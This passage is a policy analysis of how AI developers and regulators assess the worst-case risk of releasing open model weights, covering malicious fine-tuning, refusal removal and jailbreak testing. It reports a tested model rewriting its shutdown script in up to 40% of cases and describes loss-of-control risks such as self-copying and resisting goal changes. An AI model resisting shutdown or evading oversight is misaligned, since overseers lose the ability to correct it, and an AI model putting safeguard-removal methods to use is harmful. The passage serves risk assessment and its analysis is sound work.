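A more significant gap was that OpenAI did not ask METR to consider an attacker with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. As with stripped copies, it would take only one capable publisher to make the weights available to others.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI invited outsiders to review the experiments rather than repeat them because large-scale malicious fine-tuning takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests few attackers could match OpenAI's effort. But it also leaves the public dependent on a developer's own account of how hard it tried.

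A developer has a reason not to try too hard in these tests, because a higher score could stop the release. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, says OpenAI is the only company to have committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, but finds limited evidence that it has done so.

### How the worst case could be worse

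The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated what gpt-oss can do. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it covered cryptography puzzles well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results with software that divides an attack among several copies of a model. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and say that returning the model to an earlier kind of training, with the filtered-out documents restored, might have raised its abilities further.

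So W was the worst that OpenAI's team could produce with the methods it tried in 2025. A later team may produce something worse from the same weights. Since OpenAI can't withdraw the weights, it needed to leave a margin between W and T for future improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI did not publish the figures an outsider would need to calculate that margin.

### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and sound, on 15 July 2026. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July. The company describes its assessment in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

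Its internal tests covered knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats and the ability to put that knowledge to use. They also covered a wide range of ordinary misuse, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access to the model:

| Tester | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and eating disorders |
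| FAR.AI | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming and sabotage |

Thinking Machines Lab also carried out a fine-tuning study to find Inkling's worst-case capabilities. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports testing versions with suppressed refusals for weapons and cyber risks, "to estimate latent capability with safeguards removed", but gives no scores for them.

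The safety scores in the card are for the model as released. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, compared with 77.6% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Thinking Machines describes refusal safeguards as shallow and advises businesses to put filters such as Llama Guard around the model instead of relying on its refusals. It did not present Inkling's score as a large safety advantage over DeepSeek, as a developer that credited refusals could have.

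Thinking Machines Lab concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models, and reached the same conclusion in its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). This is believable because Inkling trails Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on general benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and two tests of software repair. These results are only indirect evidence, though, because a model can be behind in general and ahead in one hazardous skill. For example, gpt-oss was ahead of its open-weight rivals on TroubleshootingBench despite being roughly level with them elsewhere.

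Thinking Machines recognises that staying behind the most dangerous models is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Handling images could be important in biology. OpenAI had counted gpt-oss's restriction to text as a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory, and Inkling is not restricted to text. The published documents give too little detail to show how Thinking Machines weighed this.

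OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both a threshold and existing models. Thinking Machines based its decision about Inkling primarily on a comparison with existing open-weight models, so Inkling could have passed even if those models were already too dangerous. The company has published no threshold. It describes its essay as a high-level framework and plans to follow it with more detailed criteria, including conditions for stopping.

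### What counts as a fair comparison

OpenAI gives a good reason for considering marginal risk. A developer can do little to limit misuse once the weights are public, so what matters is how much a release changes what people could already do. That change is hard to estimate because the developer has to test the new model and the old ones under the same conditions.

Take the invented developer from earlier sections, whose model completes 12 of 100 hazardous tasks with its refusals in place and 50 after malicious fine-tuning. Suppose that a rival's open-weight model completes 30 when testers get past its refusals with clever prompts, and 48 after the same fine-tuning. The developer could then calculate the marginal risk in three ways:

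| New model | Existing model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 12, as released | 30, with clever prompts | 18 fewer tasks |
| 50, after malicious fine-tuning | 30, with clever prompts | 20 more tasks |
| 50, after malicious fine-tuning | 48, after malicious fine-tuning | 2 more tasks |

Only the last comparison measures what the release would add for an attacker willing to modify either model. The first comparison counts the new model's refusals as a safeguard but leaves out the rival's, so it implicitly gives credit for C.

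OpenAI's comparison resembled the middle row. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models, but used jailbreak prompts to get answers when those models refused. They also tested the rivals without a browser, except that they used Perplexity's research tool as a rough stand-in for DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The researchers acknowledge that these differences favoured gpt-oss in the scores, so its marginal risk probably looked larger than it was. This makes their conclusion that the risk was small more convincing.

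Closed models such as o3 need different treatment because the public can use them only through the developer's service, with its protections running. The researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that refused nothing, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. That version is useful for judging whether gpt-oss reached High capability, but it is a poor baseline for marginal risk because an attacker might never get that much help from the real service.

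The researchers accept that two models with equal capability scores may not be equally easy to run or fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Inkling-Small scores higher than the full Inkling on one software test, 80.2% to 77.6%, with less than a third of the parameters, and a compressed version of Inkling-Small can also run on one high-end processor. A model that doesn't raise the best available score could still give many more people access to that level of capability if it is easier to run.

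### How small steps add up

OpenAI's release decision shows how much a comparison can depend on timing. When the company began testing, its main open-weight rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing. OpenAI added them, found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The same weights might have looked like more of an advance if OpenAI had released them earlier.

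Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the most dangerous public model completes 15 of the 100 tasks after malicious fine-tuning, and every developer promises to exceed the highest existing score by no more than two tasks. The next three releases could complete 17, 19 and 21 tasks. The third would cross a threshold of 20 even though every developer had kept its promise.

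Something like this has happened with general ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the larger gpt-oss model scored 14.9% without tools. Less than a year later, Inkling scored 29.7% on the text questions. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, gpt-oss scored 62.4% and Inkling 77.6%. Test conditions may have differed somewhat, and neither benchmark measures dangerous skills. But each company judged that its model added little to what was already available, and available models had improved a great deal between the two decisions.

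OpenAI's researchers foresaw this problem. They warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or even Critical, the framework's top level, without any single large jump. They want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed ceiling would work in the invented example because the third model's developer would have to stop at 20 whatever its rivals had done. DeepSeek faces the same problem because it also uses tiers based on comparison with other models.

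### Would holding a model back make anyone safer?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that withholding a model does little good when equally dangerous ones can already be downloaded. If OpenAI had not released gpt-oss, someone who wanted help with biology could have used Kimi K2, and researchers, small companies and people in poorer countries would have lost a useful model that they could run privately. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, only a few companies could end up knowing how to train and deploy AI.

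For a single release, this is largely right. If the existing models are equivalent to the new one, withholding it has a real downside and hardly any benefit. But the developer has to show that the models are equivalent once their safeguards are removed, and that the new one isn't much cheaper or easier to use.

The reply works less well as a policy for every developer. It cannot justify releasing the first model to reach a given level of danger, because no equivalent exists yet. It also depends on one developer's decision having no effect on the others, but each release raises the baseline that competitors can cite to justify their own. A developer could be right that its own restraint would achieve little, even if the group's releases together raise the risk. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger if other developers are likely to follow, which one company can influence but not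 guarantee.

### When low capability is no longer an option

OpenAI's researchers warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High capability. A developer could then no longer clear them for release by showing that W < T, because malicious fine-tuning would take them over the threshold.

Closed models were already approaching that point in 2025. In July, the month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites estimates that open models lag four to eight months behind closed ones. If that applied to biology, open-weight models would have matched ChatGPT Agent by about March 2026. This calculation is rough because the estimates are based on general performance, and OpenAI's classification may have been cautious.

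The change is clearer in cybersecurity. In 2025, OpenAI placed every model it had tested well below its High capability threshold, and gpt-oss couldn't finish a single cyber range unaided. By 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as the restricted Claude Mythos Preview at building browser exploits.

Developers may also find it harder to prove that a model is below a threshold, even when it is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic warned, when discussing its closed model Claude Opus 4.6, that it might soon struggle to show convincingly that a model falls short of the next threshold. A developer of open weights needs that assurance more, because it can't rely on monitoring instead.

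OpenAI's researchers suggest making models that resist training for particular tasks, and making society better able to withstand biological and cyber threats. For the first, they cite TAR, the tamper-resistant method whose protection Qi and colleagues had largely undone in their retests.

Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, proposes widening access to a model in stages. The model would start as a monitored service for selected users, then become available for hosted fine-tuning, and eventually have its weights released if the evidence supports it. Defenders could use the time to repair their systems, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today might be safe enough later. The company could also stop before the last stage.

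By contrast, developers could still make the marginal-risk argument for models above High. Once one developer had published weights that dangerous, every other developer could point to them and truthfully report that its own model added very little risk.

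## What do DeepSeek and Z.ai count when they decide on open weights?

DeepSeek and Z.ai both publish the weights of models near the frontier, and in late 2026 both endorsed rules for deciding when to do so. DeepSeek does not count the filters on its own servers when it assesses a model for open release. It is less clear whether DeepSeek also disregards refusal training, because press accounts of its policy mention no test with the refusals trained away. The framework Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI comes closer to excluding refusals, although under one passage they could still count.

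### DeepSeek's tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. Zhao (赵, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It includes a model copying itself, resisting changes to its goals or seeking power.

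The hosted service and the weights need separate approvals, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website doesn't automatically qualify for download. For the weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models that people can use through an API. The result puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Where the model stands | Condition for publishing the weights |
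|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, mitigations, a test without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee approves |

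A red line is an outcome DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each risk area, since a model that trails others overall may still lead in one dangerous skill. Reaching L3 in any one area triggers the strictest condition. That makes sense for open weights, because a developer can't release a model's chemistry skills while withholding its hacking skills.

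The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Liu reports that they come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. But the committee includes people from both groups, so some members help decide whether to delay their own product.

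DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with other open-weight models, and the previous section showed how a series of releases can raise that baseline. The red lines partly address this problem because they stay fixed when a competitor releases a stronger model. DeepSeek also records each release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk. But the red-line analysis starts only at L2. If the strongest open-weight model were already past a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would still be L1 and would skip that analysis.

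DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. According to the technology desk of the news site ifeng, the alternatives are to pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Removing the ability needs the most care, because unlearning has often hidden an ability that a little fine-tuning then restored.

### Mitigations that still work after release

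Cheng (程, 2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that at L2, DeepSeek must strictly implement its mitigations and prioritize those that remain effective after release. Neither of Meta's frameworks states such a preference. The effect of this preference depends on which of DeepSeek's mitigations remain effective after release.

Cheng describes three groups of safety measures at DeepSeek. For the first, which it calls intrinsic safety, DeepSeek checks the sources of its training data, cleans and filters the text, and then trains the model on labelled examples and with reinforcement learning. The second consists of external guardrails around the hosted service. The third applies specifically to open weights. DeepSeek publishes a model card and sometimes a technical report, sets licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm, and follows public reports and research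 about the model after release.

The guardrails don't qualify, since they stay on DeepSeek's servers. The measures in the third group outlast a release, but none of them limits what a recipient can do with the weights. A model card helps an honest company deploy the model safely. Licence terms give DeepSeek grounds for complaint against someone it can identify, which is little protection against a person planning a chemical attack. DeepSeek also releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, whose standard text doesn't restrict how people use the material.

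The remaining category, intrinsic safety, combines data filtering with refusal training. Filtering tends to last if DeepSeek uses it to remove hazardous science and not just spam and duplicates. Refusals don't survive fine-tuning, but they still work in copies that nobody has modified, so a DeepSeek employee could truthfully say that they "remain effective after release". The preference at L2 constrains DeepSeek only if it takes that phrase to mean that a mitigation still works after someone has tried to remove it.

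### What the guardrail-free test removes

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek retests the model with its service-level protections switched off. Zhao describes this as a way to approximate what outsiders will have once they hold the weights, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) gives the same account. The rule is sound because people who download the weights never receive those protections.

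The accounts differ slightly on which models must take the test. Liu reports that every candidate for open release must, while Cheng lists the test among the conditions for L2. Most of the coverage supports Liu's account. The difference would matter for L1 models, which are otherwise released under the ordinary procedure.

None of the accounts mentions a test in which DeepSeek first trains away the model's refusals, and DeepSeek's use of the word "guardrails" suggests that its guardrail-free test doesn't include this step. In Cheng's account, guardrails are external protections that DeepSeek treats as a complement to the safety the model gets from training, so removing only the guardrails would leave the refusals in place.

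The invented developer from earlier sections, whose limit is 20 hazardous tasks, could run a guardrail-free test in this narrow sense by switching off the filter. The model would complete 12 tasks, so the developer would publish the weights. A recipient who spent a small sum on fine-tuning would then have a model that completes 45.

In the earlier notation, let C, the credit for removable safeguards, be the sum of F for filters and R for refusals. The hosted service passes if S − F − R < T. The narrow guardrail-free test sets F to zero, so the weights pass if S − R < T. The stripped-weights rule also sets R to zero. Under the narrow test, DeepSeek would have removed the credit for filters, which is the hardest to defend, but kept the credit for refusals, which the evidence hardly supports.

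On a more favourable reading of the policy, a model's tier depends on ability alone, so refusals can't lower it. DeepSeek evaluates three things in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the mitigations available in that release channel reduce the risk enough. Refusals needn't affect the first result, because testers can measure ability with harmless questions on the same subject, as the WMDP test does, or with a copy of the model that refuses nothing. Liu describes the tiers as a comparison of capability, which fits this reading, but Cheng describes L1 as a comparison of risk, which leaves more room for refusals to count.

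Refusals could still count under the second question. According to Liu, DeepSeek argues that a model that can deceive people is different from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is reasonable for loss of control, where the worry is what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. It is a weak reason for comfort about weapons or cyberattacks, because a model's reluctance to help with an attack comes mostly from refusal training, which an attacker with the weights can undo with further training.

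At L3, the safety margin could make up for some of this. DeepSeek compares residual risk with the red line and requires a gap, M, between them. If testers leave the refusals in place, the weights pass when S − R ≤ T − M. If M is at least as large as R, then S ≤ T for any weights that pass, so the model would stay within the limit even if every recipient removed the refusals. A model that completes 5 tasks with refusals and 18 without them has a margin of 15 below the limit of 20, which is enough to cover the 13 tasks that removing refusals adds. A model that completes 12 with refusals and 45 without them has a margin of only 8, which is too small to cover the additional 33.

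To know whether the margin covers R, someone has to measure R by testing the model with its refusals removed. Outsiders may not be able to check the result. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses of the margin. The company promises that each model card will name the risk areas it assessed, summarise the results and give its reasons for the release. A card that listed scores with and without refusals would show which rule DeepSeek had applied.

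### DeepSeek-V4-Pro with and without its guardrails

DeepSeek had paid for some relevant evidence shortly before it published the policy. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of the company's main model with the April version and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance, and Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

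Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested. It counted biology and chemistry as separate areas, while DeepSeek's policy combines them. The model could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people interpret genetic sequences or work out why a laboratory experiment had failed.

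By that comparison the model would be L1 throughout, so DeepSeek could publish its weights without a red-line analysis or a committee vote. But Concordia AI stresses that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in use, and it found the model's protection against deliberate attack rather weak. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used adaptive jailbreaks, which are prompts revised in response to the model's behaviour. Adding the guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most for biological risks.

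Those 18 to 47 points measure F under attack, and someone who downloads the model gets them only by setting up their own filters. With its guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but that result applies to DeepSeek's service, not to the downloadable weights.

The results without guardrails don't show the worst case either. Concordia AI based its conclusions on black-box tests through an API, where testers can send prompts and read the answers but cannot change the weights, so the model they attacked presumably still had all its refusal training. The testers did check their records for refusals that might have lowered the capability scores, which makes those scores more trustworthy than a plain count of correct answers. But they didn't estimate what someone could achieve by training the model further. The fall under jailbreaks is already a bad sign for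 anyone hoping to count refusals as a safeguard, because it took only prompts.

In shutdown tests that involved no attacker, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was in a test. If the difference is real, a well-meaning company that runs the downloaded weights without a filter would get the higher rate by default.

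The framework that Concordia AI published with Z.ai in the same month leaves out loss of control. Brian Tse and colleagues say that no substantial evidence shows open release making this risk worse than closed release does, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. Tse and two of his co-authors also worked on the DeepSeek evaluation, which suggests that open release may make the risk worse, though a single benchmark that the model may have recognised is not substantial evidence.

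DeepSeek had seen a similar pattern in its own work. Its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 compared the model's safety with that of other companies' models. *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an unofficial summary, describes six public safety benchmarks and an in-house set of tests with 28 subcategories. R1 did about as well as other leading models on the general benchmarks and worse on intellectual property. DeepSeek's risk controls around the model combined a keyword filter with a second model that reviewed content. Parameter's *DeepSeek Flags Safety Bypass Risks in Open AI Models* reports that DeepSeek's models scored slightly above rivals but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks without external protection. These second-hand accounts give little detail, but they suggest that DeepSeek knew well before its 2026 policy how much of its safety record depended on software that it didn't ship.

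### Concordia AI and Z.ai's worst-case rule

The framework by Tse and colleagues applies its worst-case standard only to open weights. That standard considers what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. Developers may assess a hosted model as they intend to run it, with its instructions, refusal training and monitoring in place.

Applied to the invented model, whose limit is 20 tasks, the different assessments come out as follows.

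| What the developer assesses | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The hosted service, with refusals and a filter | 3 |
| The weights without the filter, as in a narrow guardrail-free test | 12 |
| The stripped weights | 45 |
| The weights after malicious fine-tuning, as Tse and colleagues recommend | 50 |

Tse and colleagues say that worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning are necessary before an open release. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights, and they want tests of built-in safeguards to cover other ways people modify models, such as compressing them, editing them directly or merging them with other models. DeepSeek's guardrail-free test, as the press describes it, requires none of these measures.

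They also argue that the threshold for unacceptable capability, measured on the model as released, should be lower for open models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody supervises them. This works as a rule of thumb for a developer who has tested only the released version. A developer who has already measured the worst case shouldn't lower the threshold again to allow for fine-tuning. It still has reason to leave some margin, since it can't monitor what people do with the model.

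Society's ability to cope also affects the threshold. Tse and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable when the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the conditions in which they run it together exceed what society can absorb. They give the example of companies that make DNA to order checking their customers' requests. If every such company did this, the same advice from a model would be less dangerous. The framework sets no numbers for these factors and relies on an overall judgement, so two careful developers could disagree about the same model.

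### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues turn that judgement into a decision by placing each model in a zone:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for versions that people might make from it, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer may publish the weights in full.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with mitigations by the developer and by the sites that host the files. The developer uses a restricted or staged release, such as access for approved researchers, or offers the model through an API while it considers publishing the weights.
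- **Red:** the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends the release until it has assessed the model again.

The green zone is at least as strict as the stripped-weights rule. If the uncensored version must be acceptable, a developer can't rely on refusal training to make the model acceptable, or on a safeguard model that recipients may choose not to run. The developer could still include both to benefit ordinary users. The invented model would fail at 45, and its score of 12 wouldn't change that.

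This seems to conflict with a statement in the same chapter. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is "the only mitigation that continues to apply" once the weights are out, and that residual risk therefore depends largely on whether the training survives. If so, refusals can lower that risk, and a developer could ask for credit in proportion to how durable they are. But if the risk has to be acceptable in an uncensored copy, their durability shouldn't matter.

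One way to reconcile the two is to apply them to different zones. A model is green only if it would be acceptable without any refusals. If it isn't green, the developer has to judge whether the risk is tolerable, and the durability of the model's safeguards can count in that judgment. Tse and colleagues introduce the statement while discussing the yellow zone, which supports this interpretation. But they also accept the evidence that a little fine-tuning undoes safety training, so ordinary refusals would count for almost nothing even in the yellow zone.

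They ask developers to report a wider range of uncertainty for open-weight models, which might give a permissive developer leeway to understate the risk. Suppose it estimates the remaining risk at 12 tasks if the refusals hold and 50 if a capable attacker removes them. Quoting the midpoint of 31 would treat the two outcomes as equally likely for each user. For a popular model, somebody will almost certainly remove the refusals and share the result, so the estimate should be closer to 50.

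The word "only" is also too strong, because data filtering continues to apply after release too, and Tse and colleagues count it elsewhere in the framework among the most durable defences. A developer who wants to move a model from yellow to green would do better to change what the model learns than to train it to refuse more firmly.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example of choosing between release channels. Z.ai cited dual-use risks, since the same skills could help attackers and defenders, and first let approved security partners evaluate the model in controlled conditions. It then widened access and opened the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

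This order has two advantages. Z.ai could still have decided against the last step, and security companies get time to repair flaws before the public has the weights, as with the staged release in Meta's 2025 framework. In the earlier notation, these repairs lower S by making the world somewhat harder to attack, so the second advantage doesn't depend on a removable safeguard.

The last step of a staged release, publishing the weights, still has to be justified on its own. After Z.ai published the weights, people easily removed the refusals and shared the modified copies, so the refusals added little to the protection that the staging had provided.

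GLM-5.3 built browser exploits so well in Anthropic's tests that it could hardly have been in the green zone for cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues don't assign it a zone in their example, and Z.ai released the weights before it published the framework, so it would be unfair to fault the company for not following it. A staged release fits the yellow zone, but it can end in the same unrestricted download as a green-zone release, and anyone can then make an uncensored version.

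A developer who follows that route needs a reason why releasing the weights is acceptable at the end when it wasn't at the beginning. The partners may have found less danger than the developer feared, or the most important software may have been fixed in the meantime. Z.ai's completed evaluations could have given such a reason, but the example describes only the order of the steps, not the test results that justified the final one. It also leaves open whether Z.ai's testers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, a step the framework now treats as necessary.

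## What do researchers and governments say should be tested?

Researchers who have proposed rules for open-weight releases mostly want developers to test what an attacker could turn the model into, not just the model as published. Governments ask for less. European Union law requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate severe risks even when the weights are open, but the American and Chinese documents on this question mostly give advice.

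The proposals differ on which of four versions of a model the developer should assess: the package as shipped, the weights without the outside filters, the weights with the refusals removed, or the weights after malicious fine-tuning. The hypothetical model from earlier sections passes only in the first two versions.

### Proposals to test the worst case

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) covers protections inside the model, protections around it, and steps in the release procedure. The institute's researchers consider two measures especially important: filtering the training data, which lowers the risk, and a full-access audit, in which testers measure the risk by modifying the weights. The institute calls worst-case tests after hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases.

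Filters and refusals do not count in such a test. The institute still recommends shipping filters, for much the same reasons as Tse and colleagues. Its advice is not binding, and it describes its ratings of the measures as its researchers' best guesses.

Casper and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, reach the same conclusion in their list of 16 open technical problems. They discuss only safeguards that apply to open-weight releases and that a recipient cannot trivially disable, which excludes output filters. They also leave out ordinary refusal training. They chose this scope for a research agenda, not as a release rule, but a developer who used it to decide on releases would be applying something close to the stripped-weights rule.

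Like Tse and colleagues, they want testers to look beyond fine-tuning. Researchers have hardly studied whether attackers could defeat tamper-resistant models by compressing them, merging them with other models or training a second model on their answers. If everyone tests against the same one or two attacks, a developer can build a superficial safeguard that stops those and little else. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests already gives developers an incentive to build such safeguards.

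*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of open weights. Few researchers in these debates defend testing only the published version of a model.

Most developers still do little of this testing. When Casper and colleagues published their list in March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported such a study for Inkling, without scores. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers mostly rely on evaluation practices designed for closed models, which miss the risks specific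 to open ones. They propose a numbered list of replacements. Only one family met the first four, and most met none of those four.

### Proposals to test durability

Other proposals would test how well a safeguard resists removal. The article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point on Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark calls for models to be tested before any open release for resistance to "abliteration", the removal of a model's refusals. It also recommends extending legal obligations to the companies that run open-weight models for others.

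Testing how hard a model's safeguards are to remove does not measure how dangerous the model could be without them. A small model may lose its refusals in a minute and still be unable to help anyone build a weapon, while a large model may be extremely dangerous once $50,000 of fine-tuning has removed its refusals. A developer who reports only how long the refusals lasted omits how dangerous the model is afterward, which is the figure to compare with a release threshold.

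*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a tiered system of access to AI models. Developers would open a model only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but would be useful to science, the developer could let credentialed researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with patient data. The developer could also offer a sandbox where people experiment with the model without receiving the weights.

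These channels differ in whether the people using the model can remove its safeguards. In a sandbox the filters keep running, so a developer can reasonably count them. A credentialed researcher with a copy of the weights can remove the filters like anyone else, so the protection comes from the choice of researcher and ends if one copy leaks.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues are more willing than the UK institute to count safeguards when considering fully open release. They name unlearning and the tamper-resistant method TAR as promising, though early-stage, safeguards. In a shorter statement of the idea, the Centre for Future Generations suggests asking whether a model is safe to release under current conditions "or what additional safeguards would be needed to make it safe". An added safeguard could then change the decision from no to yes, so the decision depends on how hard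 evaluators try to break that safeguard. TAR is a discouraging example, since Qi and colleagues had largely defeated it months before *Beyond the Binary* appeared.

| Proposal | Version the developer should assess | Credit for removable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | After malicious fine-tuning, with full access to the weights | None in the worst-case test |
| Casper and colleagues | After fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering | None for filters; tamper resistance counts if it makes removal burdensome |
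| Singapore Consensus | After malicious fine-tuning | None in the worst-case test |
| Tse and colleagues | After malicious fine-tuning | None for full release; durable safeguards may count in borderline cases |
| Combating Terrorism Center article | With attempts to remove the refusals | Depends on resistance to removal |
| Özcan and colleagues | Against specific threat scenarios; version left open | Possible, with credible evidence that the safeguards work |

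### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms from such models. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties with fines. The Act does not specify which version of a model the provider must test.

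The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose final version came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and those that don't must show compliance another way. Özcan and colleagues note that Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code. Meta declined to sign.

The Code requires a signatory's safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. The signatory must also consider how it will release and distribute the model. As under Meta's 2026 rules, refusal training that is adequate for a model offered through an API could therefore be inadequate if the company releases the weights for download.

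Under the Code, a signatory may subtract C, the credit for its safeguards, when calculating residual risk, but only the part of C that would withstand the attacks that its form of release makes possible. The Code lists refusal training, filters, data filtering and staged access as possible safeguards, and doesn't exclude any of them for open weights. Given the evidence about fine-tuning, however, a signatory could honestly claim almost no credit for refusal training or filters.

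The requirement for robustness is weak because of the word "sufficiently", for which the Code sets no number of training steps, budget or list of attacks. A developer could run one short attack, see it fail and declare the safeguard robust, much as some academic papers have done. Two other provisions limit this leeway. Evaluators should be as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as real misusers could be, and signatories should leave a safety margin in case the model's capabilities improve after the assessment or people circumvent or deactivate its safeguards.

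EU regulators also have to respect proportionality, which bars them from imposing burdens greater than their purpose requires. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies this to testing by plotting each possible evaluation by its burden and by how much it reveals. An evaluation is worth considering only if it reveals more than any less burdensome one. Testers start with light methods, move to heavier ones when the results are inconclusive or suggest higher risk, and stop when they are confident enough in the estimate. Quantifying how much a test reveals is still an open problem. Even so, a developer that objected to malicious fine-tuning as too burdensome would have to name a less burdensome test that reveals as much about the open weights, and prompting the published model reveals less.

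### The United States and China

American federal policy offers little guidance on whether to test a model with or without its removable safeguards. In its 2024 report, the NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions for good. It recommended that the federal government collect evidence on the models, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if necessary. It didn't tell developers what to do with a model's refusals before testing. The NTIA wrote the report under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* observes that government bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

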